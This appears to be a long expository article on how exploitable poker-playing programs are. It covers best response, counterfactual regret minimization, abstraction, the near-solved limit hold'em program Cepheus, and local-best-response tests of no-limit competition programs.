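# Exploitability of poker programs with and without search during play

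## Exploitability, and the two ways a poker program can choose its moves

Poker has long been the standard test case for computer programs that must act on incomplete information. Unlike chess players, who see the whole board, poker players must bet without seeing their opponent's cards, and every bet reveals something about their own. Programs now beat professionals at the two-player game. The obvious measure of their progress is match winnings. Another is exploitability, which is how much a program would lose, on average, to an opponent who knew its strategy completely and made the most of that knowledge. This amount is precisely defined in a zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses. It is never below zero, and in two-player poker some strategy reaches zero.

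A poker program can follow a strategy that its developers computed in full before play began, or it can use search, which means computing a new strategy during the hand for the situation it is in, much as a chess program looks ahead from the current position. Whether search makes a program harder to exploit is a different question from whether it helps the program win.

### Heads-up hold'em

Most of the research concerns heads-up Texas hold'em, the two-player form of the game. To start each hand, one player puts a forced bet called the big blind into the pot, and the other puts in half as much, the small blind. Each player then receives two private cards, and the first of four betting rounds begins. The second round comes after the dealer turns up three public cards (the flop), the third after one more public card (the turn), and the last after a fifth (the river). On their turn, a player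 may fold, which ends the hand and gives the opponent the pot; call, which matches the opponent's bet (with nothing to match, this is a check); or raise. If neither player folds, both show their cards, and the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot. The players swap blinds after every hand.

In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every bet and allow at most four bets in a round. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any amount up to all of their remaining chips. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) measures how much this freedom enlarges the game by counting information sets, or decision points. An information set consists of everything the player to act can see, which is their two private cards, the public cards and the betting so far. It covers many possible states of the game,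 since the opponent could hold any of about a thousand hands. Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. The no-limit game of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips and the big blind is 100, has 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹. Researchers usually quote these sizes as 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶⁰.

The cards are the same in both games, so the whole gap comes from the bet sizes. Part of it exists only because the stack is divided into so many chips. An earlier version of the competition also gave each player 200 big blinds, but as 400 chips with a big blind of 2, and that game had only about 10⁴⁸ information sets. Johanson remarks that a program with a stack of 20,000 probably gains little from distinguishing a bet of 99 from a bet of 101.

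Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where a game is one hand. A player who always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 750 mbb/g. A program with an exploitability above 750 mbb/g would therefore lose less by folding every hand than by playing against the opponent that beats it by the most.

### Strategy, range and best response

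A strategy assigns a probability to each legal action at every information set, including those that may never arise in play. The probabilities matter because an opponent can anticipate bluffs made at predictable moments, and because in games with hidden information an equilibrium may exist only in randomized strategies.

A player's range is the probability that the player holds each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands, given the play so far. After each action, Bayes' rule multiplies each hand's old probability by the probability that the strategy takes that action with that hand, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a strategy always raises with a pair of aces and raises one time in four with a seven and a two. After a raise, a pair of aces is four times as likely relative to seven-two as it was before. Because the calculation depends on the strategy, the same raise from a player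 with a different strategy would imply a different range.

A best response is the strategy that wins the most against one fixed, fully known strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone; each is a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give the same average result, the value of the game, and an equilibrium strategy secures at least that value against anybody. Exploitability is the shortfall from this guarantee. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, write it as

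exp(σ₁) = u₁(σ\*) − u₁(σ₁, BR(σ₁)),

where u₁ is the first player's average winnings, σ\* is an equilibrium and BR(σ₁) is a best response to the strategy σ₁. The first term is what the player would win in equilibrium. The second is what the player actually wins with σ₁ when the opponent answers it perfectly.

In poker, the value depends on the seat. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) proved in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that the dealer, who posts the small blind, has the advantage in limit hold'em. If the players swap seats for a second hand, the advantage cancels and the value over the two hands is zero. A program's exploitability, averaged over the two seats, is therefore the rate at which it loses to a best response. For a player who always folds, that rate is 750 mbb/g.

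A player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average, but may fail to punish an opponent's mistakes. This guarantee holds only with two players. With three or more, players can each follow an equilibrium strategy and still do badly, because their strategies may belong to different equilibria.

### Why match results do not measure exploitability

Rock-Paper-Scissors is a simple example of the problem. Suppose the winner of each game gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. In equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. If one player instead chooses Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is always to play Paper. Paper wins half the games, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average profit of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game, so the Rock-heavy player has an exploitability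 of 0.25. Against the equilibrium player, though, the Rock-heavy player breaks even on average, however long the match, because every choice wins, loses and ties equally often against an even mixture.

The winner of a match can even be the more exploitable player. Someone who always plays Paper wins 0.25 per game against the Rock-heavy player but is four times as exploitable, with an exploitability of 1, because Scissors beats Paper every time.

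The same thing happens in real poker. Lisý and Bowling (2016) report in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that no match among the three best no-limit programs in that year's competition was won by more than 24 mbb/g. Yet the programs they tested had exploitabilities of several big blinds per hand, or thousands of mbb/g. Luck makes match results even less reliable. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues estimate in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that a player with an edge of 10 thousandths of a bet per hand needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

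Exploitability alone does not fully measure how good a player is. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) compares a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both lose to their worst-case opponent, so they have the same exploitability, even though the first is clearly better. Head-to-head results add information, but they can fail to rank players consistently, because one program can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

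### Conventions, and how to compute the number

Papers define exploitability differently, and the resulting values can differ by a factor of two. Brown and Sandholm's formula gives one player's loss. Schmid adds that loss for both players, calls the sum NashConv, and uses "exploitability" for half of it. A pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium when neither player's loss exceeds ε.

If both players in Rock-Paper-Scissors use the Rock-heavy strategy, each would lose 0.25 to a best response, so the sum is 0.5 and the average is 0.25. If one of them switches to the equilibrium strategy, the sum falls to 0.25 and the average to 0.125, although the Rock-heavy strategy is as exploitable as before. For a poker program that plays both seats, the average over the seats, which is half the sum, is the natural figure because it equals the program's loss per hand to a best response in a match with alternating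 seats.

Computing any of these figures exactly means computing a best response. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary decision problem with chance events. A computer can solve it by working backwards from the ends of the hands, choosing the most profitable action at each information set. To identify that action, it needs the fixed player's range at that point, so it must first carry the probabilities forward from the deal. The calculation covers the whole game, which makes it demanding in limit hold'em and impossible in no-limit.

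In the larger game, researchers settle for a lower bound on exploitability. No opponent can win more than a best response does, so if an opponent wins 300 mbb/g from a program on average, the program's exploitability is at least 300 mbb/g. One opponent used for this is local best response, a simple player that knows the program's strategy and looks one action ahead. A low result is weaker evidence than a high one, because a cleverer opponent might have won more.

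### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most strong programs compute their approximate equilibria with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. CFR is a form of self-play based on regret, which is how much more a player would have won by choosing a given action instead of playing as they did.

Suppose a player chooses Rock and loses 1 to Paper. Paper would have tied and Scissors would have won, so the player's regret is 1 for Paper and 2 for Scissors. Under a rule called regret matching, the player keeps a running total of the regret for each action and chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. In the next round, the player therefore chooses Paper with probability one third and Scissors with probability two thirds. Over many rounds, regret matching drives the average regret towards zero, whatever the opponent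 does.

There are far too many complete plans for playing a poker hand for a program to keep a regret for each one. CFR instead keeps a separate set of regrets at each information set. It weights them by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to that point if the player were trying to get there, which is the "counterfactual" in the name. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so the program can limit its overall regret by reducing the regrets at each information set separately.

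In the basic version, each iteration covers the whole game. The program uses the regret totals to form a current strategy for both players. It then carries the players' ranges forward through the possible actions and cards, and passes the resulting winnings back to earlier decisions. Finally, it updates the regrets and adds the current strategy to a running average.

The average is the output. The current strategies may never settle down: two players who simply best-respond to each other's latest choice can go round from Rock to Paper to Scissors for ever. But if both players' average regrets are below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. After T iterations the average regret of a player is at most

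Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible winnings, |I| the number of the player's information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them. The important part is 1/√T. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations, and gaining a decimal place takes a hundred times as many. It is only an upper bound, and actual runs often converge faster.

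### Abstraction and the blueprint

Memory is the obstacle because standard CFR stores two numbers for every action at every information set, one for the regret and one for the average strategy. Johanson calculated that this takes 523 terabytes for limit hold'em, even after merging hands that differ only in a swap of suits. The no-limit competition game would take about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

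The usual remedy is abstraction, which means solving a smaller game that resembles the real one. Card abstraction groups similar hands, and the program plays every hand in a group the same way. For limit hold'em, Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten groups in each betting round by the expected square of a hand's eventual chance of winning. This measure favours hands that later cards will make clearly strong or weak over hands that will stay middling. The grouping reduced the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ to 5.73 × 10⁷.

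A version of CFR that sampled the cards brought the strategy's exploitability below 13 thousandths of a bet per hand after 200 million iterations and to 2.2 thousandths after two billion, which took less than 14 days on four processors. Those figures apply only to the abstract game, where opponents group their hands in the same way. Zinkevich and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy could still lose heavily to an opponent who can tell apart the hands it groups together. Schmid cites earlier findings that a strictly finer abstraction can produce a strategy that is more exploitable in the full game, though in practice larger abstractions have tended to give stronger programs.

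No-limit hold'em also needs betting abstraction, which allows only a few bet sizes, often fractions of the pot. A real opponent can bet an amount that is missing from the abstract game, so action translation treats the bet as a similar one that is present. If the opponent bets 12,000 and the nearest sizes in the abstraction are 10,000 and 15,000, the program must respond as though the bet were one of those. It then misjudges the price of a call relative to the pot, which good poker decisions depend on.

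The result is a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game computed before play. Brown and Sandholm use the word for any approximate solution, whether or not it comes from an abstraction. They point out that in a heavily abstracted game, the blueprint may be far from a true equilibrium.

### Computation before play and during play

A program that relies on a blueprint alone does almost no computation during play. It looks up its hand group and the translated betting sequence in a table, reads the action probabilities and picks an action at random in those proportions. Developers can instead train a policy network, a neural network that maps a situation directly to action probabilities, and have the program choose actions from its output. The network can respond to situations that did not appear in its training, and it takes far less memory than a table for the full game would. When compared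 with search, both strategies count as "precomputed" because the work of finding them is finished before the hand begins.

With search, the program does some of that work during the hand. It takes the current public cards, pot and bets, and computes a strategy for what can follow (the subgame). According to Schmid, the main attraction is that the program can concentrate on the situation that has arisen, whereas a precomputed strategy must cover every situation that might. The program can therefore make finer distinctions between hands or bets, and if the opponent makes an unusual bet, it can compute a reply to that exact bet. Chess and Go programs have long worked this way. Poker programs were slow to follow because the right play in a subgame depends on what the players could have gained elsewhere in the game, so a program cannot safely solve the subgame in isolation.

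Most programs that search during play also rely on computation done beforehand. DeepStack stores no strategy for the whole game and computes one at each decision (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). But it uses neural networks to estimate what each hand is worth, so that the search can stop before the end of the game, and its developers trained those networks in advance on millions of random poker situations. Libratus, the program built on Brown and Sandholm's methods, uses no neural networks. It starts from a blueprint strategy stored in a table and computes replacements for parts of it during the hand. When such a program proves hard to exploit, the reason could be the preparation, the search or the combination. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that keep the prepared part fixed and switch the search on and off.

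A program that searches still has an exploitability if its play amounts to a definite strategy. Moravčík and colleagues note that DeepStack's does, because its computation is deterministic and always gives the same probabilities in the same situation, even though the action drawn from them varies. A program whose choices depend on earlier games does not meet this condition. Schmid's example is a player who rotates strictly through Rock, Paper and Scissors. The overall frequencies match the equilibrium exactly, but an opponent who has noticed the pattern wins every game. For such players, Schmid uses the average result over a whole series of games against the worst possible opponent. Even when a searching program's strategy is definite, the computation needed makes its exploitability hard to measure in practice. A tester can read a stored strategy directly, but has to rerun a searching program's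 search in every situation the test reaches.

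## Limit hold'em: a precomputed strategy measured exactly

Until 2011, nobody had measured how exploitable any serious program was in the poker games that the annual competition uses. Even for limit hold'em, the calculation took too long, because the game has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, counting both players' cards. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues estimated in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that a computer examining three billion states per second would need ten years to go through them once. They found a way to compute an exact best response in just over a day on 72 processors.

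### How the calculation became feasible

The conventional method works through the game separately for each hand the best-responding player might hold. The fixed player cannot see that hand, so their range is the same whichever hand it is, except for hands that share a card with it. The method may therefore look up the same probabilities 1,326 times, once for each possible hand.

Johanson and colleagues instead worked through the public tree, whose branches are the bets and public cards that both players see. At each point, their program carries forward the fixed player's whole range and passes back a list of values, one for each hand the best responder may hold. On the best responder's turn, the program picks the most profitable action for each hand separately. The arithmetic is unchanged, but one lookup now serves every hand. They put the speedup at about 110 times.

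A second speedup comes at the end of each hand. Once all five public cards are out, each player can hold 1,081 different hands, and comparing every hand with every other takes more than a million steps. Because the result depends only on which hand is stronger, the program can instead sort the hands by strength and go up the list once, keeping track of how likely the opponent is to hold a weaker, equal or stronger hand. Two players cannot hold the same card, so for each hand the program subtracts the probability of all opposing hands that contain either of its two cards. This subtracts the hand that contains both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. The answer is exactly the same, and the evaluation runs 7.7 times faster.

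The third reduction comes from suits. A flop of three hearts is equivalent to a flop of three spades if the players' cards change suit to match. If the strategy under test treats such cases alike, the program can examine one of them and weight the result by the number of equivalent cases. This makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. Finally, the calculation splits into 24,570 independent parts, each starting from one flop and one sequence of first-round bets. Each part takes about four and a half minutes, and together they take 76 processor-days. Any number of them can run at the same time.

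### What the first measurements found

Several developers let Johanson and colleagues measure their entries in the 2010 competition. Against a best response, the entries would lose between 135 mbb/g (a version of the University of Alberta's program Hyperborean) and 422 mbb/g (Littlerock). All were less exploitable than always folding, and far less exploitable than always calling (1,163) or always raising (3,698). Still, 135 mbb/g is more than two and a half times the 50 mbb/g that a strong professional hopes to win. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent could win that much without knowing the program's strategy in advance.

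The competition results barely reflected these differences. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, had an exploitability of 300 mbb/g, more than twice that of either Hyperborean entry, yet it beat one by only 3 mbb/g and the other by 1. PULPO was more exploitable than another program, GS6 (399 mbb/g against 318), but lost less to Rockhopper (9 mbb/g against 37). PULPO also won the competition's other limit event, which rewarded total winnings against the whole field. Its developers had accepted higher exploitability in order to beat weak opponents.

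### When a finer abstraction makes things worse

All these programs relied on card abstraction, and their developers generally assumed that a finer abstraction would give a less exploitable strategy. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) had already shown in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that this assumption can be false. They used Leduc hold'em, which is small enough to solve exactly. It has six cards (two kings, two queens and two jacks) and two betting rounds. Each player receives one card, and a single public card is dealt after the first round.

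In one test, neither player could tell a jack from a queen in their own hand. The first player's equilibrium strategy for this abstract game had an exploitability of 272 thousandths of a small bet per hand in the full game. Exploitability rose to 360 when both players could tell all three ranks apart. In a no-limit version, it rose from 238 with all-in as the only bet to 373 when a pot-sized bet was added.

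A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this happens. Suppose a player chooses A or B and the opponent chooses c or d. A wins 8 against c and 0 against d; B wins 5 against c and 6 against d. If the abstraction contains only B and c, the solution is B, which wins at least 5 in the full game. Refining the abstraction by adding A changes the solution to A, which wins 8 because the opponent in the abstraction cannot play d. In the full game, the opponent can play d and hold the player to 0.

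Waugh and colleagues proved that refining the player's own abstraction can never increase exploitability if the opponent in the calculation has every option of the full game. In Leduc, exploitability fell from 219 to 69 to 55 as the player's abstraction distinguished more cards. But including such an opponent in the calculation seemed infeasible for a game as large as hold'em.

Larger abstractions helped more reliably in limit hold'em than the Leduc results had suggested. Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping hands, and with each of them exploitability fell as the abstraction grew. But as CFR kept improving a strategy within the abstract game, the strategy's exploitability in the full game first fell and then slowly rose, which they compared to overfitting. An exact equilibrium of the abstract game was not the least exploitable strategy available in it. Solving a version of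 the abstract game that paid the winner 7% extra gave a strategy with an exploitability of 227 mbb/g, against 235 for the equilibrium of the unaltered game.

*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) describes a practical way to use the full-size opponent. In its algorithm, CFR-BR, one player learns with CFR inside an abstraction while the opponent plays the full game. To save memory, the program draws some of the public cards at random, computes the opponent's best response for the play that follows, and then discards it, so only the opponent's earlier decisions need permanent storage. With an abstraction of ten hand groups per round, CFR-BR reached an exploitability of 93 mbb/g, compared with 305 for ordinary CFR. With the much larger abstraction behind the 2011 Hyperborean, it cut exploitability from just over 100 to 41.

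More than half of the exploitability in these two cases therefore came from the way developers solved the abstract game, and at most the rest came from the coarse grouping. Even a strategy with only two groups of hands per round, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, had an exploitability of 218 mbb/g, lower than most of the 2010 entries. However, the CFR-BR strategies lost matches to the more exploitable CFR strategies by 17 to 26 mbb/g in the two abstractions where Johanson, Bard and colleagues compared them.

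### Cepheus

CFR-BR finds the least exploitable strategy that an abstraction can express, so reducing exploitability much further required a finer abstraction or none at all. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced Cepheus, a program that plays limit hold'em without abstraction. Its strategy covers every decision in the game and merges only hands and public cards that are equivalent by suit. That left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, about a thousand times more than anyone had handled before. At four bytes per number, CFR would have needed 262 terabytes.

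They used a faster variant of CFR, CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin had invented. Its main change is to the running totals of regret. Ordinary regret matching lets a total fall far below zero. If an action has a total of −100 and then starts to gain 1 per round, the player ignores it for another hundred rounds. CFR+ never lets a total go below zero:

Qₜ(a) = max(0, Qₜ₋₁(a) + rₜ(a)),

where rₜ(a) is the regret for action a in round t and Qₜ(a) is the running total. An action that becomes good therefore returns to use at once.

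Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) proved in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that this rule has the same worst-case guarantee as ordinary regret matching. They also gave a partial reason why CFR+ is so much faster in practice, which the shared guarantee does not explain. When regret is measured against a plan that may switch actions up to k − 1 times over T rounds, the total regret under this rule is at most kL√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions and L limits how far their values can differ in any round. Under ordinary regret matching, the total can grow in proportion to T even if the plan switches only once.

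CFR+ also covers the whole game in every iteration, whereas most large CFR programs sample parts of it. This made heavy compression worthwhile, because each time the computer unpacked a block of data it updated everything in it. Tammelin and colleagues rounded the numbers to integers and sorted the cards so that similar situations were adjacent. The program could then predict each value from earlier ones and store only the error. The data took up 10.9 terabytes on the disks of a 200-machine cluster. The run lasted 68.5 days, with 1,579 iterations of about an hour each, and used 900 years of processor-core time.

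With CFR+, unlike with standard CFR, the current strategy itself tended towards equilibrium. Bowling and colleagues found the average strategy more exploitable, so they kept the current one. Using the accelerated best response, they computed its exploitability as 0.986 mbb/g. The separate figures for the two seats show that the dealer's advantage in equilibrium is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g.

On this basis, they call the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the strategy secures the value of the game from the first deal, though not necessarily from every position that mistakes could lead to. "Essentially" rests on a statistical argument. Imagine someone who plays a perfect best response to Cepheus for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so to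 be 95% sure of finishing ahead, the player would need an average edge of

1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds,

or 1.05 mbb/g. Cepheus gives away less than that, so even this opponent would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of ending a lifetime of play behind. The threshold is a convention based on human speed, and a computer could play 61 million hands much sooner. The exploitability itself does not depend on the convention, and it is less than a hundredth of the best 2010 entry's.

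### Old programs against a near-perfect opponent

Cepheus also let researchers compare exploitability with match results against a nearly optimal opponent. Bowling and colleagues ran a two-million-hand match between Cepheus and each of several earlier programs. These included Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's annual competition entry; Polaris, which the university built for matches against professionals; and the CFR-BR strategy that had reached 41 mbb/g in 2012. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, notes that the CFR-BR computation continued after the 2012 publication.

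| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

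Both columns mostly fall over time, but the losses to Cepheus are a small fraction of what a best response would win, because a near-equilibrium strategy does not target an opponent's particular weaknesses. Polaris, which had an exploitability of 235 mbb/g, narrowly beat professionals in 2008, so human experts did not find most of its weaknesses either.

The 2009 Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than any earlier program in the table but was by far the most exploitable. Its developers had used strategy grafting, which Waugh, Bard and Bowling introduced in *Strategy Grafting in Extensive Games*. Grafting solves an abstraction in separate fragments, which allows a much finer abstraction. Bowling and colleagues attribute the rise in exploitability to this piecemeal solving, since nothing guarantees that the fragments form a sound strategy together. Programs that solve a subgame during play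 have the same problem.

### What limit hold'em establishes about precomputed play

The programs in the table reduced exploitability from 298 mbb/g to less than 1 without needing search. The reduction came from larger abstractions, better ways of solving them and, finally, solving the game without abstraction. A precomputed strategy is therefore exploitable when the game is too large to store or the stored version represents the real game inaccurately, not merely because it is precomputed.

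No-limit hold'em is too large to solve without abstraction. Its data would take up 10¹³⁸ yottabytes, and compressing them as tightly as Cepheus's would reduce that by only about a factor of ten. Developers therefore have to return to abstraction, which they also used for the highly exploitable programs that Lisý and Bowling tested. A program that searches in no-limit hold'em is competing with precomputed strategies built on abstraction, and the benefit of search depends on how much of the lost accuracy it recovers during the hand.

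## No-limit competition programs: precomputed play under local best response

The leading no-limit programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, like the limit programs before Cepheus, played precomputed strategies built on abstraction. Lisý and Bowling introduced local best response (LBR) to test them because an exact best response was infeasible to compute. LBR works on any program that can report, within a few minutes, how it would act with each hand it might hold.

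### How LBR chooses an action

LBR plays ordinary hands of poker against the program under test. It has access to the program's strategy but not its cards, so it can calculate the program's exact range. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to the 1,225 two-card hands that contain neither of its own cards. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. LBR tracks each hand separately, so the calculated range stays exact even when the program treats some of those hands as identical.

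On its own turn, LBR estimates the value of each action on a simple assumption: the program may fold in reply to a bet, but otherwise both players will check or call until the end of the hand. Folding counts as zero. To value a call, LBR runs through every way the remaining public cards could fall and finds the probability w that its hand beats the program's range. If the pot holds P chips and LBR must add c to stay in, then

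U(call) = w·P − (1 − w)·c.

For a bet or raise of b chips on top of the call, LBR first asks the strategy how often it would fold each hand, and adds up the total probability of a fold, f. It then reduces the probability of each hand according to how often the program would fold it, and finds its chance w′ of beating the range that remains. The value of the bet is

U(b) = f·P + (1 − f)·[w′·(P + b) − (1 − w′)·(c + b)].

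The first term covers the cases where the program folds and LBR takes the pot. In the other cases, LBR either wins the pot plus the program's matching b chips or loses the c + b chips it just put in. LBR takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no action has a value above zero.

Suppose all five public cards are out, the pot holds 100 chips and there is no bet to match. LBR's hand beats only 20% of the program's range, so a check is worth 20 chips. If the program would fold the weakest 70% of its range to a bet of 100, every hand that calls beats LBR, and the bet is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 chips, so LBR bluffs. If the program folded only 60%, the bet would be worth 20 chips, the same as the check. LBR can profit from such small errors because it uses the program's exact folding rate.

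The assumption about checks and calls affects only LBR's choice of action. Betting in the actual hand continues normally, and LBR recalculates on its next turn. If the assumption is wrong, LBR may choose a worse action and win less. But it still plays by the rules and sees only its own cards and the public ones, so its average winnings are a valid lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error.

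LBR also suits programs that search. If LBR considers n bet sizes, it may have to query a stored strategy for 1,326 hands after each possible bet. A program that solves the current subgame computes its action probabilities for all those hands at once, so a test hand takes only about n + 1 times as long as an ordinary one.

### Why LBR does better by waiting

Lisý and Bowling first tried LBR on a player who always calls. The best response to this player is to wait for all five public cards and then go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. This happens on half the hands, and the all-in bet wins three quarters of the time. With the competition's stacks of 200 big blinds, the profit is 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

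LBR won only 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in all four rounds. It went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, and later cards often made its hand the weaker one. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the first two rounds, its winnings rose to 49. They used the same restriction in most of their tests of real programs.

### Results for the competition programs

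Lisý and Bowling tested two no-limit versions of Hyperborean and two programs from the 2016 competition: Eric Jackson's Slumbot, which finished second, and Unfold Poker's Act1, which finished third. The developers of the winner, Baby Tartanian8, could not take part before the paper's deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected that program to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk limit.

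Each result averages 2 × 50,000 duplicate hands, in which LBR and the program play every deal from both seats so that luck partly cancels out. The tests differed in the bets LBR could make and the rounds in which it chose its own actions. In all other rounds, it checked or called. The longest list of bets contained all-in and 55 sizes relative to the pot, from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times it. "Program's own bets" means the sizes in the program's abstraction, which Lisý and Bowling knew only for Hyperborean.

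| LBR's options besides fold and call | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–4 | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| None | 3–4 | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | – |
| Pot-sized bet, all-in | 3–4 | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| Program's own bets | 3–4 | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
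| 56 bets | 1–4 | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bets | 3–4 | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

*LBR's winnings in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals.*

Every entry is a lower bound, so the highest figure in each column is the most informative. The smallest of these, Act1's 3,302 mbb/g, is more than four times the loss from always folding (750 mbb/g). LBR won at least 407 mbb/g from each program even when it only called or folded.

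The results depend heavily on LBR's settings. With 56 bets, LBR won 574 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014, and 4,675 mbb/g when it waited until the third round. Against Slumbot, it won less with 56 bets than with only the pot-sized bet and all-in. More options can reduce LBR's winnings because it takes whichever bet looks best under its crude assumption, whereas a true best response could ignore any option that didn't help.

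Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1. Lisý and Bowling take this as another mismatch between match results and exploitability. LBR's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability, so they show that both programs are highly exploitable but cannot establish which is more exploitable.

### Grouped hands or missing bets

A program that relies on abstraction can lose money because it groups hands or because its abstraction lacks the opponent's bet size. The Hyperborean tests help separate these causes. When LBR uses only bets from the program's own abstraction, the betting stays within the abstract game that the program has solved. If CFR has solved that game well, any large loss must come from how the program groups hands. Lisý and Bowling say this condition generally held for recent entries.

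Under this restriction, LBR still won 4,743 mbb/g from the 2013 Hyperborean and 4,789 from the 2014 version. Adding other bet sizes increased its winnings by about 300 mbb/g against the 2013 program but not against the 2014 one. Lisý and Bowling concluded that grouping hands accounted for far more of the exploitability they had found than restricting the bets did. However, LBR handles long lists of bets poorly, so a better opponent might have gained more from the extra options.

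To see what happens without grouped hands, they tested a large program called "Full Cards". It distinguishes every hand but allows only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in, which keeps its strategy small enough to store. It also plays with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200, so its results are not strictly comparable with those of the competition programs.

Full Cards is a good approximation to an equilibrium if the opponent keeps to the same four actions, since an exact best response then wins only 90 mbb/g. But when LBR could use all 56 bets in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 ± 87 mbb/g. With only the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in, it still won 1,849.

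### Action translation

These losses come from action translation, in which the program treats an unfamiliar bet size as one it has stored. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the program folds half its hands to a bet of 100. An opponent who bluffs with a hand that always loses when called wins 100 half the time and loses 100 half the time, so the bluff breaks even. If the opponent bets 50 instead and the program treats the bet as 100, the program still folds half its hands, but the bluff risks only 50 and earns 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 chips on average.

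Large bets cause the opposite error. Calling a bet of 100 into this pot is profitable if the hand wins more than a third of the time, but for a bet of 200 the threshold rises to two fifths. A program that treats the larger bet as the smaller one will call with hands that are too weak, and the opponent can profit by making such bets with strong hands.

With hard translation, the program always treats a given bet as the same stored size. Soft translation varies between nearby stored sizes, so the program might treat a bet of 12,000 as 10,000 in some hands and as 15,000 in others. Its response therefore doesn't change suddenly at a fixed bet size. The 2,403 mbb/g result was for hard translation. With soft translation, LBR still won 1,981 ± 224 mbb/g.

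Soft translation complicates the test because the program picks the stored bet size at random, so a single query does not reveal its true action probabilities. Lisý and Bowling estimated these probabilities from ten draws and used a separate draw for the program's actual action. LBR therefore had no advance information about that draw, and its winnings were still a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

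Full Cards eliminated the hand grouping that made the competition programs so exploitable, but its short list of bets made it exploitable too. Developers have to divide limited storage between hands and bets. Lisý and Bowling thought that getting close to equilibrium in the full game would take "a substantial paradigm shift". Later programs could solve the subgame again with the opponent's actual bet included, instead of translating the bet.

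### When LBR fails to win

Full Cards also showed the main weakness of LBR, which is that it can fall far short of an exact best response. With only folding, calling, the pot-sized bet and all-in, LBR lost 536 ± 87 mbb/g to a strategy from which an exact best response with the same actions would have won 90 mbb/g, a gap of more than 600 mbb/g. Exploitability is never negative, so a lower bound below zero adds no information.

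Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, observed the same failure in Leduc hold'em. They tested LBR against strategies from successive iterations of CFR. By the 34th iteration, LBR could no longer win anything, and it did even worse against later strategies. These strategies were still exploitable, but their errors had become too small for LBR to find.

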